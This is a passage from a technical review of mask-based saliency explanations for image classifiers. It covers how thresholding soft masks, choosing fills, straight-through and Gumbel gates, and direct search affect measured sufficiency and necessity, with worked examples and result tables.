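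Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, learn a soft mask over the columns of a table, together with a range of input values that should produce a given output. They threshold the mask at 0.5, fill the unselected columns with values from other rows, and score the resulting hard mask for sufficiency and necessity. The combined score, which is high only if both tests succeed, ranges from 0.750 for a credit dataset to 0.988 for a mushroom dataset. A thresholded mask can therefore perform very well, but they did not score the soft mask, so we cannot tell whether it performed better.

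To test robustness, Chen and colleagues added noise to the training inputs, relearned the explanation and measured the share of columns on which the two hard masks disagreed. The share stayed close to zero for the mushroom data and small for the other three datasets. This measure understates disagreement between sparse masks. If each mask selects two of 30 columns, two masks with no selected columns in common disagree on only four columns, or 13%. The result is also limited to tables with far fewer inputs than an image has pixels, and their masks lack the soft borders that smoothing creates.

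### A change of fill can look like a hardening loss

Trędowicz and colleagues also scored the same soft masks with two fills, without hardening them. On ten images, the average class probability was 0.934 over a blurred background similar to the one used during optimisation, and 0.682 over plain grey.

| Image | Blurred background | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.932 | 0.341 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 1.000 | 0.261 |
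| Carousel | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| Mean of ten images | 0.934 | 0.682 |

Comparing the soft mask over blur with a hard mask over grey could show a loss of 0.25 even if hardening had no effect. Trędowicz and colleagues interpret the drop as a measure of how much the masks rely on the coarse context that blur leaves in place. That seems right, and it means the marked pixels alone are not enough for the spaniel or the coucal.

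In the published results for ViT-B/16, the soft masks preserve a probability of 0.960 over blur, while the top 10% of pixels preserve 0.742 under ROAD. The difference of 0.218 does not isolate the effect of hardening, because the two measurements also use different fills, areas, numbers of steps and sets of images.

Measured necessity can depend just as strongly on how the removed region is filled. In *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, most classifiers failed on images after a classifier-dependent mask had removed the region it selected. Simple inpainting of the removed areas then raised accuracy greatly. The paper suggests that these masks were adversarial, in which case the original failure was largely due to how the region was hidden.

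### How reliable the fills are

Hsieh and colleagues test the fills themselves. They compare zeros, ROAD-style interpolation and a fill of their own, called adversarial information masking or AIM. To make it, they change the whole image slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, until its accuracy falls to about chance. Hiding a region then means copying the altered pixels into it:

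x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ x_adv

Here M is 1 where a pixel is hidden, and x_adv is the altered image.

In one check, they test whether removing the highest-ranked pixels leads to the same conclusions as removing the lowest-ranked ones. For each fill, they rank a set of explanation methods by how much damage removing their highest-ranked pixels does, rank them again by how little damage removing their lowest-ranked pixels does, and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means they are opposite. The results for ImageNet are as follows.

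| Fill | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | RepVGG-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −0.620 | −0.549 | −0.313 |
| ROAD-style interpolation | 0.760 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Adversarial pixels | 0.486 | 0.554 | 0.605 |

When removed pixels were filled with zeros, the methods that ranked best in one test tended to rank worst in the other. Some of this disagreement could be real, since sufficiency and necessity can rank explanations differently, but real disagreement should not depend so heavily on the fill. Interpolation gives the most consistent rankings on ImageNet, though not on brain scans, where its correlation for EfficientNet-B0 was −0.023. Hsieh and colleagues warn that consistency does not prove a fill is unbiased. The rankings under interpolation may agree because it leaves some of the evidence in the image.

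Another check ranks the pixels at random. The curves for removing pixels from the top and from the bottom of the ranking should then coincide, and on images they nearly do for all three fills. But the top and bottom pixels are both random sets, so the average difference between the curves is zero whatever the fill does to the image. The check therefore cannot detect harm that a fill does to both sets equally.

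The raw scores show that the method of removing pixels can itself do damage. Hsieh and colleagues measure damage as a share of the accuracy lost when the whole image is hidden, averaged over removals of up to half the image. When removed pixels are set to zero, the damage is 0.763 for random pixels and 0.762 for those Grad-CAM ranks highest. The corresponding figures are 0.535 and 0.800 with interpolation, and 0.527 and 0.724 with adversarial pixels. Scattered zeros disrupt the image so much that they do as much damage as losing the most important region. Balasubramanian and Feizi found the same effect with grey patches.

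SEAMS's benchmark shows that the choice of fill can change the ranking of methods that produce masks of different shapes. When the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first and replaced with the mean colour, extremal perturbations score 55.7 and Integrated Gradients 54.0. With the ROAD fill, the same maps score 70.4 and 83.1. Scattered pixels help the interpolation, which may explain part of the reversal. Another reason, according to Trędowicz and colleagues, is that Integrated Gradients assigns negative values to pixels that count against the label, and removing those first can raise the label's probability.

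The adversarial fill is more practical than ROAD for a direct test of hardening because the altered image has a value at every pixel, so one can blend it with the original under the soft mask and reuse it for the hard one. However, the hidden pixels then push the prediction away from the label, so a region that would be sufficient over a neutral background can fail the sufficiency test. A blurred copy also has a value at every pixel, but it leaves large shapes visible. Running the direct test with two or three such fills would show whether the measured loss comes from the mask or the background.

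### A metric that scores the thresholded region

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, propose a score that combines sufficiency, necessity and area after thresholding. They call it minimality-sufficiency integration, or MSI. Let h contain the pixels whose values are above a threshold t, and let K(h) and R(h) now be the classifier's accuracy with only h visible and with only the rest visible. Then

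base score = ½ [K(h) − R(h) + S − H]

MSI = base score − A(h)

S is the accuracy when only pixels above a threshold are visible, averaged over thresholds from t to 1. H is the same average when those pixels are hidden and only the rest of h is visible. The first difference is the hybrid objective of Fong and colleagues, applied to a hard mask. The second difference is higher when the pixels inside the region are ranked well.

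Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, each covering 10% of the image, and a classifier needs to see only one. A hard mask over the left dog has K = 1, and R = 1 because the right dog is still visible outside it. With S = 1 and H = 0, its base score is 0.5 and its MSI is 0.4. A mask over both dogs has a base score of 1 and an MSI of 0.8. Singh and colleagues want the metric to handle images with several valid explanations. It gives the one-dog mask partial credit but still scores the mask over both dogs higher.

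MSI can separate masks that insertion and deletion scores cannot. For one handwritten digit, two masks have insertion scores of 0.981 and 0.986 and the same deletion score of 0.118. One marks 25% of the image and has an MSI of 0.617, while the other marks 89% and has an MSI of −0.019.

The weight on area, however, is as arbitrary here as in the losses. A region that is larger by 10% of the image has to gain 0.1 in base score to score the same overall. The threshold t is also a choice, and Singh and colleagues recommend searching for the value that gives the highest MSI for a model and dataset. If the search uses the same images as the final score, the result will be too optimistic. Their tables also use one threshold, 0.5 or 0.4, for all methods on a dataset, although the methods distribute their values differently. Grad-CAM's wide regions might shrink considerably at a higher threshold.

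Singh and colleagues also train a small network, LAX, to produce masks that do well on the metric. It reads the internal features of a frozen classifier and outputs a low-resolution mask, which the program enlarges and multiplies with the image. The classifier then has to predict the label from the masked image. The loss is

cross-entropy of that prediction + λ · entropy of the mask

For the second term, the program turns the mask values into shares that add up to 1, so the entropy is lower when the mask concentrates on fewer pixels. With a sharp setting and a hard mask of k pixels, the entropy is close to log k. Halving the region then lowers this term by λ log 2, whatever the region's size.

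The LAX loss has no explicit necessity term, since the classifier is never run on the image with the region removed. Singh and colleagues describe LAX as optimising directly towards MSI, but the loss covers only the parts of the metric that concern the kept region and its size. The cross-entropy also uses the true label instead of the classifier's prediction, so when the classifier is wrong, LAX searches for evidence for a class the classifier did not predict.

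The table compares LAX with Grad-CAM for a ResNet-18 on handwritten digits with added noise, photographs of birds (CUB-200) and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and method | Base score | Area | MSI | Deletion AUC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.418 | 0.091 | 0.250 |
| Digits, LAX | 0.787 | 0.205 | 0.582 | 0.142 |
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 0.244 | 0.264 | −0.019 | 0.412 |
| Birds, LAX | 0.445 | 0.265 | 0.180 | 0.415 |
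| CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM | 0.374 | 0.599 | −0.225 | 0.384 |
| CIFAR-10, LAX | 0.345 | 0.337 | 0.007 | 0.581 |

On the digits, LAX leads by 0.491, of which 0.278 comes from the base score and 0.213 from its smaller area. On the birds, the areas are nearly equal and the lead comes entirely from the base score. The thresholded region improves on both datasets, although LAX trained for hundreds of epochs on each and Grad-CAM needs no training.

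On CIFAR-10, LAX has the lower base score, and its higher MSI comes entirely from marking 34% of the image instead of 60%. Its deletion score is also much worse than Grad-CAM's. Singh and colleagues attribute this to several informative regions in the same image. LAX's loss does not require the mask to cover them all.

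## Training binary masks and searching for discrete regions directly

Hardening a mask loses nothing if the mask is already binary when optimisation ends. SEAMS and the sorted-mask loss of extremal perturbations produce nearly binary masks through the way they control area. Other methods explicitly aim for binary masks, either by pushing values towards 0 and 1 during optimisation or by thresholding the mask at every step so that the classifier scores a discrete region. Direct search uses no gradients and tests discrete regions from the start.

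### Pushing mask values towards 0 and 1

The simplest way to push mask values toward 0 or 1 is to penalize m − m² for every value m. The penalty is 0 at m = 0 and m = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at m = 0.5. Its slope is 1 − 2m, so gradient descent lowers values below 0.5 and raises values above it.

A strong penalty can push a pixel's mask value to 0 or 1 too early. At a mask value of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 1, the penalty's slope is 0.8, so the value rises only if the rest of the loss falls by more than 0.8 per unit of mask. A moderately useful pixel that starts low will therefore go to 0 and stay there. Increasing the weight gradually gives the optimiser more time to raise the mask values of such pixels.

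*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) uses this penalty with a frozen classifier. It trains a small mask-generating network from scratch for each image, which takes seconds. The masked image has to reproduce the original label, the probabilities of the other labels and the activations in several layers. Further terms penalise the mask's area, its roughness and any change of label when the hidden pixels contain random noise.

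The m − m² penalty has little weight in their published settings. For a photograph of a house finch, the penalty's weight is 0.3 and the area weight is 15. Both terms are sums over the pixels, so their combined slope is between 14.7 and 15.3 at every mask value, almost the same for high values as for low ones. The masks are probably binary mainly because the method also applies a threshold during training.

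In one example, a mask that kept about 5% of a dog photograph raised ResNet-18's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53. Suhail and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of irrelevant background. Under Bharti and colleagues' measure, the same rise is a sufficiency error of 0.27. The results are for individual images, and the seven loss weights differ from one image to the next. The results therefore show that small hard regions can preserve a label, but not how reliably the method finds them with fixed settings.

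Sagemüller and Verdier alternate gradient steps with a "soft projection", which moves every mask value slightly towards the nearer end:

m ← ½ · [tanh(ζ(2m − 1)) / tanh(ζ) + 1]

The values 0, 0.5 and 1 do not change. With ζ = 0.8, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.62, then 0.64, then 0.67, and passes 0.99 after 17 applications if nothing else changes it. Each change is small, so the gradient steps between applications can still reverse it.

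They compared identical settings with and without the projection on 100 images per dataset, using the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest value lies on the annotated object. The projection lowered the score from 80.5% to 76.4% on the VOC photographs and from 46.2% to 40.6% on COCO. On the harder images, it helped on VOC and hurt on COCO. So the projection did not improve localisation overall, though the samples are small and the test does not measure sufficiency.

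### A straight-through step with numbers

Thresholding a mask blocks gradient-based training because the threshold function's derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The straight-through estimator applies the threshold when computing the score but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. *Hide-and-Seek* (Tagaris and Stafylopatis, 2020) describes this estimator for a pair of networks, one that hides pixels and one that classifies what remains.

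Consider a single patch that supplies a fraction min(1, 2.5m) of its evidence at visibility m, the early response used in earlier examples. Let the loss be

0.5m − min(1, 2.5m)

The loss is 0 when the patch is hidden and −0.5 when it is fully visible, so the patch should stay visible. The value before the threshold starts at 0.52, the threshold is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1.

The threshold turns 0.52 into 1. At full visibility the response is flat, so the gradient comes only from the area penalty and is +0.5. The straight-through rule applies this gradient to the value before the threshold, which falls to 0.52 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.47. The threshold turns this into 0, which hides the patch. At zero visibility the response is steep, so the gradient is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 and the value rises to 0.67.

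| Step | Value before the threshold | Patch | Gradient | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | visible | +0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.47 | hidden | −2.0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | visible | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.62 | visible | +0.5 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.57 | visible | +0.5 | 0.52 |

The cycle then repeats, so the final mask depends on when the run stops. Switching the patch on changes the loss by −0.5, but the estimate has the wrong sign when the patch is visible and is four times too large when the patch is hidden. These errors occur because the gradient measures the effect of fading the patch slightly, while the threshold only allows the patch to be fully visible or fully hidden.

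If the response were proportional to m, the gradient would be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in both states, which is correct. The bias therefore arises, like much of the hardening loss, because the classifier does not respond in proportion to visibility. Training through a threshold still has an advantage. Every score computed during training belongs to a hard mask, so a program can keep the best mask it has tested, even if the updates that led to it were poor.

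Tagaris and Stafylopatis also replace the threshold with a random draw, in which a value p is the probability of showing the pixel. In the example, the expected loss is −0.5p, so its derivative is −0.5 and showing the patch every time is best. But the straight-through estimate of that derivative averages 0.5p − 2(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.8, so training stalls there. An unbiased alternative multiplies the loss by b − p, where b is the 0 or 1 drawn, but in an image with many patches the loss depends on every draw at once, so the estimate is very noisy.

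Training both networks together was also unreliable. Tagaris and Stafylopatis trained a fixed-threshold version 40 times on CIFAR-10, using four ways of initialising the networks. Only seven runs hid at least 90% of the pixels while keeping at least 90% of the normal accuracy. Some collapsed to hiding every pixel or none.

### Random gates and their temperature

The Gumbel-softmax method makes the random draw smooth. For a mask value with logit h, it draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

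m = sigmoid((h + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to 0 or 1. The table shows two draws for a pixel kept with probability 0.6.

| Temperature | Mask value if u = 0.5 | Mask value if u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

At any temperature, the mask value exceeds 0.5 in 60% of draws. A high temperature leaves many pixels half-visible, so the classifier again scores blended images. A low temperature gives nearly hard masks but makes the gradient erratic, because the derivative with respect to h is m(1 − m)/τ, which is almost zero for most draws and large for the few that land near 0.5. Some programs therefore start with a high temperature and lower it. Others round the mask value when computing the score and use the smooth version for the gradient, which brings back the straight-through bias.

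Even at a low temperature, a Gumbel gate never reaches exactly 0 or 1. The Hard Concrete gate stretches the smooth value over a slightly wider interval, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. If the interval runs from −0.1 to 1.1, a smooth value of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. The gate therefore has a nonzero probability of being exactly 0, and this probability changes smoothly with the logit, so an optimiser can penalise the expected number of patches that are at all visible. This penalty is the same for a patch at 0.1 as for one at 1, whereas the usual area penalty is smaller for a faded patch.

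*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) explains vision transformers using a modified Hard Concrete gate. Fourteen small networks read the image patches and the transformer's internal layers, and each produces a gate for every patch. A patch's mask value is the product of its 14 gates, so a single zero hides it. Training minimises the number of visible patches while keeping the change in the predicted probabilities, measured by the KL divergence, within a margin of 0.1. This margin is easier to interpret than a weight that balances score against area. Hidden patches receive a fill that is learned along with the gates and is the same for every image.

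After training, the program stops sampling and reports the expected value of each gate, because Nalmpantis and colleagues want a smoother map. This makes the output soft again, and interpolating between patches to get a value for every pixel softens the borders further. Multiplying the gates also lowers the values. If a patch has 14 gates, each with an expected value of 0.95, their product is 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49, and a threshold of 0.5 would drop the patch despite the high value of every gate.

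Nalmpantis and colleagues report that in practice the maps "collapse to hard boundaries", which affects their scores on CIFAR-10. Removing the lowest-ranked patches first gives an area under the accuracy curve of 21.8, compared with 17.8 for the best of three other methods (higher is better). Removing the highest-ranked patches first gives 12.9, compared with 9.8 for the best alternative (lower is better). They explain that a mask that marks a whole aeroplane gives no useful order for removing its parts.

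They also trained a transformer to count the red cells in a 3 × 3 grid of coloured cells. Either the red cells or the non-red cells are enough to find the answer. Their method consistently selected one of these two sets, while three competing methods sometimes failed to. But if the mask hides all the red cells, the transformer could count the learned fill in their place, so the result may depend on the fill as well as on the visible cells.

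### Discrete masks did not improve localisation

Phang and colleagues tested whether making masks discrete helps when the rest of the method stays the same. They trained a network to produce masks for a ResNet-50, using a sufficiency term and a necessity term. Some versions kept the soft mask, and others passed it through a Gumbel layer to make it binary. They also compared three fills, a blur and two inpainting networks (CA-GAN and DFNet).

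One set of masks explained a frozen classifier. For the other set, the classifier kept learning from masked images, and the masking network trained against a pool of the classifier's earlier versions. The table gives localisation error in per cent (lower is better).

| Mask and fill | Frozen classifier | Pool of classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, no infill | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| Soft, blur | 36.2 | 34.2 |
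| Soft, CA-GAN | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| Soft, DFNet | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Binary, CA-GAN | 42.9 | 38.1 |

Phang and colleagues conclude that neither infilling nor discrete masks improved localisation much. In these figures, the binary masks are worse than the matching soft masks by 3.5 and 4.5 percentage points. Part of the difference may come from tuning, because they searched over temperatures for the binary masks but kept the area and smoothness weights chosen for soft masks. With the frozen classifier, the average mask value rose from 42% to 56%. The public version of CA-GAN had also trained only on rectangular holes.

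They explain that there was little left to gain because most of the soft masks already had values close to 0 or 1. The localisation test also hardens the soft masks, by thresholding each one at its mean before drawing a box. The experiment therefore compares masks hardened during training with masks hardened afterwards, and hardening them afterwards located objects better.

This does not mean that the second approach is more faithful, since a mask can preserve the label and still fit the annotated box badly. Training against a pool of classifiers improved localisation, but Phang and colleagues warn that such masks may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier, because they are trained to cover everything that any classifier might use. Settling whether discreteness improves faithfulness would require comparing the sufficiency and necessity errors of the two kinds of region at equal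 area, with the same classifier and fill.

### Limiting the number of pixels during optimisation

A top-k cut after optimisation discards pixels that the optimised solution depended on. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) applies the cut repeatedly during optimisation, so that the remaining mask values can adjust. It minimises the classification loss plus total variation, subject to a limit on the number of nonzero mask values.

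Their solver, the alternating direction method of multipliers, works with three copies of the mask. A gradient step improves the first copy and pulls it towards the other two. To update the second copy, the solver keeps only as many of the largest values as the limit allows and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two, (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3) becomes (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0). In the third copy, all values must lie between 0 and 1. The solver keeps running totals of the differences between the copies and uses them to correct the next round. The published experiments use 50 rounds.

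The result is sparse but not binary, since a kept pixel can have any value up to 1. The printed algorithm also returns the first copy, which meets the limit only to the extent that the copies' values match. A user who wants a definite region still has to raise the surviving values to 1, which changes the composite image.

Sunger and colleagues developed the method for images of retinal blood vessels on a black background. On 100 test images, it beat nine other methods, including extremal perturbations, on accuracy after the highest-ranked pixels were inserted or deleted. Part of this lead is probably due to the mask being able to mark only vessels. Most of the other methods also marked background pixels, which are black both before and after they are replaced. On small photographs of clothing, the method did better on insertion, but two simpler methods did better on deletion.

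### Networks that output their own sufficient region

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train the classifier itself to produce a hard region. The network has two outputs, a prediction and a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Pixels at or above 0.5 form the region S. The program then changes the pixels outside S and runs the network again. The loss has three parts:

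prediction loss + λ · loss for changing the predicted label + ξ · sum of the pixel values

The second part scores the thresholded region, while the third penalises the values before the threshold. When ξ was close to zero on MNIST, the region settled at 50% of the pixels. Bassan and colleagues think this is because the outputs start at random values around the threshold and training then does little to change them.

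They use three kinds of sufficiency. A baseline region preserves the label when every other pixel takes a fixed value such as zero. A probabilistic region does so with high probability when the other pixels are random. A robust region must preserve the label under any small change to the other pixels, which the program tests with an adversarial attack. In the main experiments, the attack could change each pixel by at most 12% of the brightness range.

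The result depends strongly on the type of sufficiency. On MNIST, a network trained for robust sufficiency selected 1.4% of the pixels, and the label stayed the same for 99.3% of images when the other pixels were attacked. When the other pixels were set to zero, the label stayed the same for only 11.8%. A network trained with zeros selected 23.7% of the pixels and preserved the label for 96.5% of images. The small robust regions are sufficient only while the rest of the digit is slightly altered but still visible.

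This approach produces an explanation in a fraction of a millisecond, but it can explain only the newly trained network, not an existing frozen one. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 4.7%, and training took about 80 hours instead of 21. The prediction and the region also come from shared layers, so the mask's shape could encode the label, as in other jointly trained systems.

### Searching among definite regions

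A direct search proposes a region, runs the classifier on the resulting image and uses the score to choose the next proposal, so it does not need a derivative. Kelly and Chockler base their search on actual causality, a theory of when one event causes another. Each pixel is a variable that can be visible or hidden, and the outcome is whether the classifier's top label stays the same. A minimal sufficient set restores the label on its own, and no smaller set inside it does. It need not be the smallest sufficient set in the image, because another object might support the label with fewer pixels.

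Their algorithm for a complete explanation, one that is both sufficient and necessary, looks for a set that also preserves a chosen share δ of the original confidence:

1. Run the classifier on the whole image and record its label and confidence.
2. Rank the pixels by "responsibility", an estimate of how much each one influences the label. ReX supplies this ranking.
3. Prepare two images, one containing only fill and one that is a copy of the original.
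4. Take the next pixel in the ranking, restore it in the first image and hide it in the second.
5. Run the classifier on both. Stop if the first image has the original label with at least δ times the original confidence and the second has a different label. Otherwise return to step 4.

In the earlier ten-pixel example, the classifier needs all three pixels of at least one dog. If the tie in the ranking goes to the right dog, the procedure runs as follows.

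| Pixels moved | Visible in the first image | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one left | other | dog |
| 2 | one left, one right | other | other |
| 3 | one left, two right | other | other |
| 4 | one left, all three right | dog | other |

The search stops at four pixels. A final pass could remove useless pixels by hiding each one in turn and leaving it out if both tests still succeed. Even then, two pixels might be removable together but not separately, since hiding more of an image sometimes restores a label.

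Kelly and Chockler report that computing all their types of explanation on an A100 GPU takes about 6 seconds per image with ResNet-50 or MobileNet, and about 16 seconds with Swin-T, a transformer. The sufficient regions averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image, across three models and three datasets. They also ran the search with rankings from two other tools. With LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered images, the regions averaged 14% of the image. With Grad-CAM, the regions averaged 2,561 pixels on ResNet-50 but 30,465 on Swin-T, about 61% of the image. Because the search tests regions on the classifier, it finds a sufficient region with any ranking, but the region is large when the ranking is poor.

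In a photograph of a washbasin, the original confidence was 0.60, and a very small sufficient region kept the label with a confidence of only 0.04. The complete explanation had a confidence of 0.76, so the algorithm had to add pixels that lowered the confidence until it matched the original, with 82% of the image visible. On average, matching the original confidence required about 53% of the image with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's.

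The label a classifier gives after a complete explanation is hidden shows how strict the necessity test is. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, hiding the region changed the label to "guenon", another monkey. The region was necessary for identifying the colobus, but not for detecting a monkey. Kelly and Chockler conclude that the classifier relied on the muzzle to tell the two apart.

### Leaving a poor region

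A greedy search can also work without a fixed ranking, by testing every remaining patch at each step and adding the one that raises the score most. Selecting ten of 196 patches this way takes 1,915 classifier runs. But when a classifier needs both wheels to recognise a bicycle, neither wheel raises the score alone, so the scores can't guide the first choice. Starting with everything visible and removing the least useful patch at each step avoids this problem, because the classifier no longer recognises the bicycle when either wheel is hidden. Removing all 196 patches takes 19,306 runs.

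A random search can instead accept a worse region temporarily. In its simplest form, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm proposes a small change to the region, such as adding or removing one patch. It always accepts a change that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises the loss by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). A higher temperature T makes the search more likely to accept a worse region.

In the bicycle example, with a penalty of 0.3 per wheel and T = 0.1, adding the first wheel to an empty region raises the loss by 0.3, and the search accepts this with probability exp(−3), about 5%. Adding the second wheel then lowers the loss by 0.7, which the search always accepts. Gradient ascent from low probabilities ended with an empty mask in the same example. The random search needs many classifier runs, and it can leave a good region, so the program has to store the best one it has tested.

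### Search and learned masks compared

Bassan and colleagues directly compare two search methods, SIS and Anchors, with Fong and Vedaldi's learned soft mask. SIS looks for small subsets of the input that are enough for a confident prediction. Anchors looks for features that keep the prediction stable when the others change. These three methods explain ordinary classifiers, while sufficient-subset training explains its own network. "Attack" and "zeros" give the percentage of images whose label stays the same after each change to the pixels outside the region.

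| Method | MNIST, area (%) | MNIST, attack | MNIST, zeros | ImageNet, area (%) | ImageNet, attack | ImageNet, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 40.4 | 97.6 | 16.7 | 79.0 | 90.9 | 267 |
| SIS | 2.4 | 98.1 | 46.1 | 0.15 | 77.3 | 262 |
| Anchors | 9.0 | 97.5 | 16.1 | 20.3 | 88.9 | 119 |
| Sufficient-subset training (robust) | 1.4 | 99.3 | 11.8 | 0.46 | 80.9 | about 0.0001 |

On ImageNet, SIS and the learned mask took about the same time, but SIS returned a region about 500 times smaller. The learned mask kept the label more often, which is unsurprising when the attack can change only 21% of the pixels. The two regions differ too much in size for the comparison to show which method selects better pixels. The learned mask's area also depends on the threshold used to make it binary.

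The MNIST comparison with zeros as the fill is more informative. SIS kept the label for 46.1% of images with 2.4% of the pixels, while the learned mask kept it for 16.7% with 40.4%. This supports direct search, but only on simple digits and with one fill. It also doesn't show that hardening caused the learned mask's poor result, because the soft mask itself might have failed with zeros.

The ImageNet figures for the attack need a control that measures how many predictions stay the same when the selected region is empty. A region of 0.15% contains about 75 pixels, and the rest of the image remains visible with small changes, so some predictions would stay the same even with an empty region. Comparing the attack's figures with this control would show how much the selected pixels contribute.

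### What a direct search guarantees

When a search stops because a region has passed its test, the classifier has already run on exactly that region. No later threshold can change the result, as long as the user receives the region unaltered. Smoothing the region's outline or drawing a box around it would require a new test.

How much the test proves depends on the definition of sufficiency. With one fixed fill and a deterministic classifier, a single run settles whether the label stays the same. With random fills, the result is only statistical: if the label stays the same in 100 independent draws, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. For robust sufficiency, a failed attack shows only that this attack found no counterexample. Bassan and colleagues note that checking even one region against every allowed change is computationally hard.

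When a region passes a test, a smaller region may pass too, and Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest one is NP-hard even with a single fixed fill. A slightly larger region may also fail. Kelly and Chockler's search stops at the first success, so it would miss a reversal like the ladybug's.

The guarantee also holds only for the fill used. SIS found regions that survived the attack on 98.1% of the MNIST images, but more than half of those regions failed when the hidden pixels were set to zero. Kelly and Chockler define explanations that have to work with several fills, which would address this, but their experiments set every hidden pixel to zero. The stopping test can include more fills, each of which requires one more classifier run per candidate.

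A search over superpixels or grid squares can return only combinations of those pieces, so the smallest region it can find depends on how the program divides the image. Bassan and colleagues measured a related effect when they made their self-explaining networks select 2 × 2 blocks instead of single pixels. The average region grew from 1.4% to 4.3% of the image on MNIST and from 13.0% to 22.9% on CIFAR-10. They did not retune the training for blocks, so some of the increase may be avoidable. They also found that the blocks were easier for people to interpret.
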